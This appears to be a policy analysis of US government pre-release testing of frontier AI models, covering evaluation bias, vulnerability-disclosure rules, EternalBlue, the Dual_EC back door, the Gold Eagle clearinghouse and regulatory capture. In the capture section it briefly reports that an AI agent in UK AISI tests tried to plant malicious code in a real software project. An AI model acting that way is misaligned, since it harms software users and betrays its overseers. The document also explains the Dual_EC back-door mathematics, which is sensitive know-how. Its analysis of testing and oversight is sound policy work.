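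Two more studies followed in 2017, and they disagreed. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database, while Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed newly approved drugs for a median of 11.7 years. In this table, a boxed warning is the FDA's most serious label warning:

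| Analysis | Drugs | Safety problems counted | Drugs approved near the deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, as corrected | 314 | Boxed warnings and withdrawals | 15% had problems, against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New boxed warnings | 3.27 times the odds |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Withdrawals for safety | 6.92 times the odds |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Boxed warnings and withdrawals | No association |
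| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Boxed warnings, withdrawals and safety communications | 1.9 times the rate |

The disagreement is partly due to small numbers. In the corrected 2008 figures, the rates were 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of the other 226, or about 13 and 11 drugs. If five of those 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink to roughly 10% against 7%, so the errors the FDA had found mattered a lot.

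The result from Downing's team is especially useful because the team had no authors in common with either side of the argument. It suggests that the link is real but smaller than Carpenter first thought. But the team also counted milder problems. Half of its 123 safety events were boxed warnings, and only three were withdrawals. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushes. Consistent with this, the team found fewer than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

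Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this difficulty by studying when regulators approved drugs. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. The researchers knew of no formal year-end quota at any of these regulators. Approvals also rose in the United States before Thanksgiving and in Asian countries before the Lunar New Year, so staff were probably trying to finish pending work before a break.

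Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies didn't appear to be timing their applications to get a hurried review. The American estimate was borderline significant, and the European one was stronger. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for market size in the United States, which matters because drugs that more people take attract more reports.

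Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators may rush to approve drugs but not to reject them because an approval is visible at once, while the harm may take years to appear. They propose limiting how many drugs are approved in any one month, or reviewing rushed approvals again before the drugs go on sale. None of these studies tested either remedy. Cohen and colleagues also point out that hasty approval could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

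The 30-day window for AI models ends without an approval decision, so an unfinished evaluation may have the same effect as a clean report. The deadline gives testers more reason to finish quickly, but no reason to prefer a favourable result unless they have another interest in one. A neutral agency would face the same time pressure, so moving the testing from the NSA to CAISI would not remove this problem, although the move would ease it if NSA staff were also spending part of the month using the model.

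### Which effect sizes don't carry over to AI

None of these figures is a sound basis for forecasting how far the NSA's findings will be wrong. Gujarat's 29% comes from a market where factories could buy a report for less than the cost of the measurements. The 80% improvement depended on having dozens of audit firms to assign at random, and few organisations could replace the NSA in a classified evaluation.

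The forensic figure of 0.85 is a maximum, not an average. It measures the gap between the scores of two opposing sides, and the experiment didn't compare either side with neutral experts. If both sides moved equally far from a neutral score, each moved by at most about 0.43. The 27% and 34% figures from medicine describe how often studies favour a sponsor that has a product to sell, and the NSA doesn't have one.

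The drug-deadline odds are the least suitable. Safety withdrawals are so rare that a few cases can change the result, and researchers still disagree about whether deadlines are linked to withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues also defined "near the deadline" as the last two months of a review. A 30-day test would fall entirely within that period, with no earlier phase for comparison.

The forensic experiment is nevertheless a good reason to expect some bias from an agency that wants to use a model, even if its staff are honest. That bias would matter most for borderline models. A few slightly biased judgements won't make a very dangerous model look harmless, but they could move a model from just above the threshold for special handling to just below it. Gujarat's auditors similarly reported many false readings just under the legal limit.

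Duflo and colleagues could see that pattern because they had hundreds of factories to compare. Only a handful of frontier models come out each year, so even a strong bias in an agency's tests might not be statistically detectable. Outsiders would probably have to repeat the test of a model to find out whether the agency had judged it fairly.

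## What happens to the software flaws an agency finds during the window?

An agency that searches software with a frontier model may find zero-days, whether it is testing the model or using it. For each one, the government faces an equities decision. It can tell the software's maker, who can patch the flaw for everybody, or keep it secret so that its own spies, soldiers or police can use it to break into computers.

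The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 has no rule for flaws an agency finds during the 30-day window. Those flaws presumably fall under the government's general process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The White House described that process in a public charter in 2017, when finding a serious flaw still took experts a lot of work. Morgan Adamski, a former NSA official, warned in April 2026 about the competing interests in these decisions, known as equities, but the order doesn't mention them.

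### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process dates from 2010, but for years the public knew little about it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools. The leak strengthened technologists' demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), and the first Trump administration responded with the charter.

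Under the charter, agencies should tell the software's maker about a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter, had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

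The process works like this:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to the secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they object, experts from both sides have seven more to settle the dispute.
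4. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by a vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If not, the government reconsiders the flaw every year.

The board has ten members: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. It also serves as the secretariat, circulating submissions and keeping records. That role gives it no extra vote, but it lets the NSA learn of every flaw that any agency submits. If CISA used Mythos to find a software flaw and recommended telling the software's maker, the NSA would hear about the flaw before the maker did.

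Members have to weigh four kinds of interest. For defense, they consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, including whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The third and fourth interests are the government's relations with industry and with foreign allies.

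The time limits add up to 20 business days, or four weeks, not counting the wait for a monthly meeting. A dispute over a flaw found on the first day of the 30-day window could therefore last almost until the window closed.

The process may also struggle with the number of flaws. In 2019 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report each year on how many flaws agencies had submitted, disclosed and exempted. Most of that report is classified, but the government must publish how many flaws were disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. The first published count, for 2023, was 39 disclosed flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks. They weren't government agencies, and most of the flaws they found would never have needed an equities decision, but an agency with the same model could easily find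 more in a month than the board is used to handling in a year. Officials would then have to decide in batches or leave the choice to whichever agency found the flaws.

The count also doesn't show how often the government chooses secrecy, because the number of flaws withheld is classified. Ten of the 39 flaws had been through the process in earlier years, so the government had apparently kept them secret for a while before disclosing them. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure is hard to interpret, since the agency could have used a flaw for years before disclosing it, and the rest might include the most dangerous ones.

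### Could a nondisclosure agreement take a flaw out of the process?

The charter exempts flaws that involve sensitive operations and flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements, that limit what the government may disclose. The details are in a classified annex.

The FBI had made a similar argument before the charter appeared. In 2016 it paid an outside party to unlock the county-owned work iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the method for an equities review because it hadn't bought the rights to the technical details. Because of the purchase contract, the other agencies and Apple didn't learn about a flaw in one of the world's most popular phones.

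Early access to AI models also comes with contracts. The June order makes access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", among other conditions, and the government hasn't published them. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in Windows with an unreleased Anthropic model. If the agreement protects only information about the model, such as how it works, the NSA could still tell Microsoft about the flaw. But if the agreement covers everything the model produces, a description of the flaw would be confidential too, and the NSA could argue that it needed Anthropic's permission to tell Microsoft. The flaw would then fit the exemption.

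Anthropic would have little reason to refuse permission, because it gave its partners Mythos to find and fix flaws. Developers want nondisclosure terms mainly to protect their own secrets, and a carefully drafted agreement would state that purpose. But the agency helps write the terms, so an agency that wanted to keep flaws could accept or even request broad wording, and later cite the contract as its reason for not submitting them.

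The agency must still catalogue exempt flaws and report them to the board's chair. The board's members get a count, and Congress gets totals by category. But the other departments lose the chance to argue for disclosure, which is the main point of having a board. The exemption could cover flaws found during the window, depending on terms that outsiders can't read. There is no public evidence that an agency has used it this way with an AI model.

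### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known flaw the NSA kept secret was in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. The agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, could take over a vulnerable machine across a network without a password. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Some of the agency's staff had worried that the flaw was too dangerous to keep, but it was producing a lot of intelligence.

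The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, began using the exploit to spread. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

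The victims could have installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for 59 days, so the NSA's secrecy wasn't the only cause of the damage. But two months was too short for many organisations to protect themselves. If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer vulnerable machines would have been left by 2017. Nobody outside the government can say whether the intelligence was worth it, because the intelligence is still secret.

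An agency can lose a secret exploit even if nobody steals it, because each use gives the target a chance to learn about it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had been using versions of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack.

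### The standard with a possible back door

EternalBlue came from the NSA's intelligence work, while Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating random numbers, came from its other mission of helping to protect information. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can often work out the secret keys. NIST published the algorithm in a standard in 2006, with the NSA's strong support.

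The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step, it multiplies Q by a secret number s and publishes most of the result as its random output. It then multiplies P by s to get the secret for the next step. Somebody who sees the output should be unable to work out s.

But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

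sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ).

The output reveals nearly all of sQ. An attacker can guess the missing 16 bits in at most 65,536 attempts, then multiply sQ by d to get the next secret. From then on, the attacker can predict every number the algorithm produces. Nobody knows a practical way to do this without d.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of keeping d, and no one can tell from the mathematics whether anyone did. In 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST told people to stop using the algorithm and then dropped it. The NSA has not publicly admitted to a back door, though its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, later called its continued support for the algorithm after 2007 regrettable.

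The weakness also became useful to others. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks had used the algorithm with its own value of Q. In 2012 unknown intruders changed that value in Juniper's code, which would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private. Juniper did not find the change until 2015.

This case more closely resembles the testing of AI models. The NSA helped write a standard while its other mission gave it an interest in a weak one, and NIST, the civilian agency, relied on the NSA's expertise. The NSA now helps write the benchmark for hacking ability, and its director applies the result. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem because NIST had published the algorithm, but outside researchers can't examine a classified benchmark.

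The NSA does sometimes disclose valuable flaws. In January 2020 it announced that it had reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft that let attackers make malicious software look as though it came from a trusted company. An intelligence agency could have made good use of that flaw. The known cases don't show whether the NSA usually discloses such flaws or keeps them, because the public doesn't hear about the ones it successfully keeps secret.

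### Britain gives its defenders the chair

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, published an account of its own equities process in 2018. GCHQ also has both missions, because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends British networks, is part of it. Unlike the United States, Britain has the defensive side lead the decision:

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies | A GCHQ board that includes other departments and agencies |
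| Who runs it | A White House official directs it; the NSA is the secretariat | A senior official, usually from the NCSC, chairs it; the NCSC's chief executive handles the hardest cases |
| Starting point | Disclose | Disclose |
| Review of withheld flaws | Every year | At least every year |
| Exemption for partners | Agreements with foreign or private partners that restrict disclosure | Flaws that a partner shared after making a similar decision itself |
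| Outside check | Reports to Congress | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge |

It's unclear whether the British or American arrangement is better. In Britain, the chair's main job is to protect people from hackers, and a judge from outside the agency can examine the agency's decisions, but the chair still works for an intelligence agency. The American board gives votes to departments such as Commerce and Energy, which have no spies who would use the flaws, but those departments may know too little about a flaw to argue with the NSA. The British list of exemptions doesn't include private nondisclosure agreements, but a flaw that the NSA found with an American model and shared with GCHQ could fall outside the British process because a partner had already considered it.

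### How often do other people find the same flaw?

The case for secrecy depends heavily on whether anyone else will find the flaw. If nobody does, and nobody steals it, keeping it secret does the public little harm. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw, and their estimates were quite different.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a typical year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software including Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that at least two people independently found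 15% to 20% of them within a year.

The two teams measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a flaw as found only when somebody made it public. Their 5.7% is probably too low, because it would leave out any flaw that a foreign spy agency also found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues used records of flaws reported to the makers of very popular software. Many researchers search that software, often for a reward, and they tend to find the easiest flaws first. A government's collection would include harder flaws in less popular products, so 15% to 20% may be too high for it.

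Even the low figure matters for a large collection. Suppose that an agency keeps 100 flaws and that others have a 5.7% chance of finding each one within a year. On average they will find 5.7 of them, or about six. If the discoveries are independent of each other, the chance that all 100 stay secret is 0.943 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 0.3%. The chance that others find at least one is

1 − 0.943¹⁰⁰ = 99.7%.

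The following table repeats the calculation with other rates. The 50% is an assumption, not an estimate:

| Yearly chance that others find a given flaw | Expected number found out of 100 | Chance of at least one out of 100 | Chance of at least one out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 15% | 15 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 20% | 20 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50% | 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

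In practice, discoveries aren't independent. A thief who gets into the agency's files can take all 100 flaws at once, as the Shadow Brokers took many of the NSA's tools, and a new search method may reveal dozens of related flaws in the same week. For a given yearly rate, this clustering doesn't change the expected number of discoveries. It raises the chance of a year with none above 0.3%, along with the chance of a year with a disastrous number.

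### Why releasing the model changes the odds

Both studies measured how often people using the methods of the time found flaws. An agency with early access to a model has a much better method than almost everyone else, but only until the developer releases the model. After that, anyone with access to it can search the same software.

The flaws an agency withholds are fairly likely to stay secret during the window. At a yearly rate of 5.7%, others would find about 0.5% of them in 30 days, so an agency withholding 100 flaws would have a 62% chance that none were found. The risk rises once the trusted partners get the model. If Microsoft is one of them, its engineers can use the model to search Windows for flaws and may soon find what the NSA found. Criminals and foreign spies may be able to do the same at the public release a few weeks later, or when other developers' models catch up.

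A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let U be the value of using a flaw secretly for a year, and p the chance that somebody else finds it in that year. D is the average harm when they do, counting finders who just report the flaw as causing none. Ignoring theft, keeping the flaw benefits the public only if

U > pD.

Suppose the benefit U is 10 units and the harm D is 100. If p, the chance that others find the flaw within the year, is 5.7%, the expected harm is 5.7 units and keeping the flaw is worthwhile. If the release raises p to 50%, the expected harm is 50 units, five times the benefit. The benefit also shrinks, because a maker who learns of the flaw from someone else will patch it, and the agency can then no longer use it. With these numbers, the agency should disclose any flaw for which p is above 10%.

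Nobody has measured p for flaws that AI models find, but there are reasons to think it could be well below 50%. Running the same model twice doesn't produce the same list of flaws. The results also depend on the computing budget and the software around the model, and the NSA may have a larger budget and better software than most criminals. The public version of a model may refuse to hack, while an agency may have a version with weaker safeguards. And if an agency found a flaw by studying source code that isn't public, outsiders with the same model would have a harder time finding it.

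The chance that others will find the flaws an agency knows about also depends on how many flaws there are. Dan Geer, a security expert, asked in a 2014 speech whether vulnerabilities were sparse or dense. Suppose a model could find 10,000 flaws in a product, and an agency knows 100 of them. If other people find 500 at random, about five will be among the agency's. If the product has only 1,000 flaws, about 50 will be. Mythos found so many flaws so quickly that some products may have a very large number, which would make others less likely to find any particular one. But searches with the same model aren't random. Different users are likely to find the same flaws easily, so the overlap is probably larger than in this calculation.

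On balance, release makes storing a flaw for years much less worthwhile, particularly if the flaw is in popular software and the model found it without much help, but it has less effect on the value of using a flaw immediately. An agency that understood this would have a reason to exploit the flaws it found within the month and disclose them afterwards, which would leave the public unprotected for that month and give software makers no head start on patches. The agency would have another reason to welcome an adverse finding that delays everyone else's access to the model, because the delay would keep the flaws secret for longer.

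Disclosure can cause harm too, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit. If the agency reports a flaw on day two, the software's maker has about four weeks to prepare before the trusted partners get the model. After a report on day 29, users may still be installing the patch while attackers are already searching for ways to exploit the flaw.

### Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June order told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for flaws so that people didn't duplicate each other's scans, check that reported flaws were real, and help software makers distribute the most important patches first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily.

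On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, which it said had already begun to take in and rank flaws. Officials confirmed that closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws for Gold Eagle, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*, which summarised a CNN report.

At first it wasn't clear who ran Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't named an agency to oversee daily operations or explained how it would protect sensitive data. It also described Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate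 repairs, not to order companies to make them.

By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, had listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers of Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports, decides which flaws are urgent, and sends flaws to software makers through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose. It doesn't replace the older channels for reporting a flaw. The alert also warned companies that the 2015 law protecting them from liability when they share information about cyber threats would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

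None of these accounts gives the number of flaws Gold Eagle has received or makers have patched as a result, so it's hard to judge how well the programme works. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That alone would be useful, since finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them.

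Gold Eagle doesn't settle what happens to flaws that an agency finds during the 30 days. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse's launch did not affect the separate framework for early access. The order also doesn't explain how the clearinghouse relates to the equities process. The most natural reading is that the equities board first decides which flaws to disclose, and Gold Eagle then handles those. An agency could also send an obviously dangerous flaw straight to the clearinghouse. Either way, Gold Eagle can help repair only the flaws that agencies give it.

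Flaws that companies report raise a different concern, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps manage the clearinghouse and might see a report before the maker has a patch ready. The equities charter covers flaws that the government discovers, and it's debatable whether that includes flaws reported by companies. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other open questions, including how long participants would keep findings among themselves and whether the programme would pass on every flaw in the same way. A public promise to use reports only for defence would remove much of this concern, and companies would probably share more.

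### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 a similar dispute arose over internet encryption, which matters more than any single program. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the government. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

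The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. According to VandeHei, the companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

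The NSA disputed the reports and said that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't mention a pause, but it describes close consultation with the government on "what to disclose and when". The two companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The government probably did ask for a pause, since two news organisations reported a request and nobody flatly denied it.

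One innocent explanation for a pause is that it would give the rest of the world more time to replace the affected encryption. No single company can patch a weakness in the mathematics, because everyone who uses the encryption has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027. The NSA's public warning supports this explanation, since each organisation that switches becomes harder for the NSA to spy on. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

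The request would also have suited the NSA's codebreakers, who would have learned of any new attack from the small team while the companies' other researchers stayed out of the work. Replacing encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so an intelligence agency could use a new attack to read years of stored foreign traffic long after the world had switched to new encryption. Both motives may have been present, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. The equities board may have had no say, because companies made these discoveries and the charter covers the government's own.

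Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cited in their statement, argued against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She objected because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. She did welcome closer coordination between the laboratories and security agencies, and accepted that researchers should take care over when they publish a dangerous discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her view of open testing is a standard one among cryptographers.

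Her argument is strongest against a long pause, during which foreign researchers could make the same discoveries while American defenders learned nothing new. A pause of a few weeks, while the government prepared its warning, would have done much less harm. So it matters who can end a pause. VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the NSA can influence how long a weakness stays secret, in addition to learning about it before almost anyone else.

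## Is there evidence of capture or bias in the government's handling of frontier models so far?

Nobody has publicly shown that an American agency skewed a finding about a frontier model, either to keep using the model or to please its developer. But outsiders have had very little to check, because the NSA hasn't published any findings and CAISI seems to have published none about a named American model since June 2026. The government's decisions about who may use the models are easier to examine. Officials explained several of these decisions badly, and the most drastic ones hurt a developer, whereas capture usually means that an agency favors the companies it oversees.

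### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry consistently steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars usually trace the idea to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase there. Stigler argued that a government can give an industry things it can't get for itself, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors. He concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. On this view, a large AI developer might welcome government testing if smaller rivals found the tests harder to pass. Stigler's "as a rule" was probably too strong, and a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses.

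Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is a real threat but complain that people diagnose it on thin evidence. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". People have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

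To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss want evidence of three things:

1. The regulation had a public purpose, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. Policy moved away from that purpose and towards what the industry wanted.
3. The industry acted to bring about the change, and its action plausibly caused a good part of it.

Proof of cause is usually the hardest evidence of capture to find. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) notes that several generations of researchers have offered evidence of correlation, which isn't enough by itself. For example, after the June export controls on Anthropic, the share price of a Chinese AI company roughly doubled, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). The company apparently benefited, but nobody suggests that it arranged the controls.

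Two other problems can look like capture from outside. An agency may serve its own operational wants without any developer asking it to, or officials may use their power to press a developer:

| Problem | Who causes it | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Developers | Records of a developer seeking a change that harmed the public, and of officials making it as a result |
| Agency self-interest | The agency that uses the model | Raw test results that differ from the agency's report, in the direction that suits its own work |
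| Pressure on a developer | Officials | A demand or penalty that the claimed security risk doesn't explain |

### How far agencies depend on developers

The government says its testing is meant to protect critical infrastructure and national security from dangerous models. But it hasn't published criteria for judging whether a particular decision serves that purpose. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards a company had to meet.

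Agencies have a reason to keep developers happy. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI build on earlier voluntary ones, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) notes that the testing depends on companies sharing information. Developers sometimes withhold a model. Ticong reported that Anthropic kept a new version of Claude out of pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

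There is little sign that this dependence has led anyone to soften their test results. AISI relies on some of the same companies, yet it disclosed that an AI agent in its tests had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. General Rudd's reported remarks to Senator Warner overstated the danger of Mythos. The one time NSA staff are known to have lost access to a model, it was because of the government's own export controls, not because a developer was unhappy.

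The Anthropic engineers reportedly working inside the NSA are a more direct channel of influence. They help staff whose director decides whether Anthropic's next model needs special handling, and friendly working relationships can make people less critical. But their reported job was to help the NSA use Mythos. Proving capture would require evidence that the engineers influenced a test or a designation, and nobody has reported that they took part in either. Small Wars Journal treated the arrangement as an example of governments securing preferential access to frontier AI. If that is right, the NSA's desire for access explains the engineers' presence at least as well as Anthropic's interests do.

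Companies also help write the government's tests. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. But the first results were unflattering to the industry, as the 30 or so frontier models Scale tested usually answered a question even after recognising that the answer could help someone do harm. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy thought officials should interpret the results themselves.

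A shift towards the industry would be most likely to show in the rules for the 30-day window. Officials cut the window from 90 days, left out open-weight models, and showed the text to large companies but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the rules. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly argues that the large companies know the rules while everyone else has to guess.

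This would be a familiar kind of capture in Stigler's theory, since it would protect established companies from new ones. But the exclusion of open-weight models also spares their developers a review that could delay a release. Nolan even understood one reported rule to mean that a company must limit its own employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Large developers would hardly have asked for that. (Other accounts suggest that the limit applies to government employees.)

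There is also little evidence that developers caused any of these choices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but nobody has published their comments, so the public doesn't know what they asked for or whether officials agreed. David Sacks, who opposed the 90-day draft, is a venture capitalist, but he was an official at the time, and a shorter window may well have been better for the public too. One of the few public requests from a large developer was for a stronger CAISI, not a weaker one. OpenAI made that request in early June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

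The case for capture would be much stronger if the companies' comments became public and matched the changes officials made. At present, large developers plausibly benefit and had an opportunity to seek that benefit, which falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic is a better example of pressure on a developer. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of its models. The Pentagon argued that depending on Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The rival explanation is that it was punishing Anthropic for rejecting its contract terms and warning other companies.

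Several facts support the rival explanation. Governments usually reserve this label for foreign adversaries. By 19 April, Axios was reporting that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they were a threat. Ten days later, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt Mythos. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

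The Pentagon's position has some logic, since a military could reasonably worry that a supplier will refuse to support some missions and still use its product until it finds a replacement. A technical assessment from before the contract talks broke down would support the official reason if it identified a real weakness in Anthropic's products or ownership. Comparing Anthropic's contract with OpenAI's could also show whether the Pentagon accepted similar limits from another company. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. On the current evidence, the designation probably had more to do with the contract dispute than with the security of the software.

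Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. Other agencies then seek exceptions to avoid being bound by one agency's failed negotiation. The NSA had such an exception, and its senior officials argued inside the government that they needed Mythos. This is the clearest known case of an agency's wish to use a frontier model affecting a government decision about it. But that decision was about whether to keep using a supplier, rather than how dangerous the model was.

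### The objection to wider access to Mythos

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials cited concerns about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says that Sacks and others believed the company had less capacity than its competitors, and that its new supply deals would take time to help.

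The rival explanation is that officials wanted to protect the government's own use of the model. If computing power was scarce, each new company given access would have competed for it with agencies such as the NSA. Restricting access would also have meant that fewer others had a powerful hacking tool while the NSA had it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint", but the company had a commercial reason to say so.

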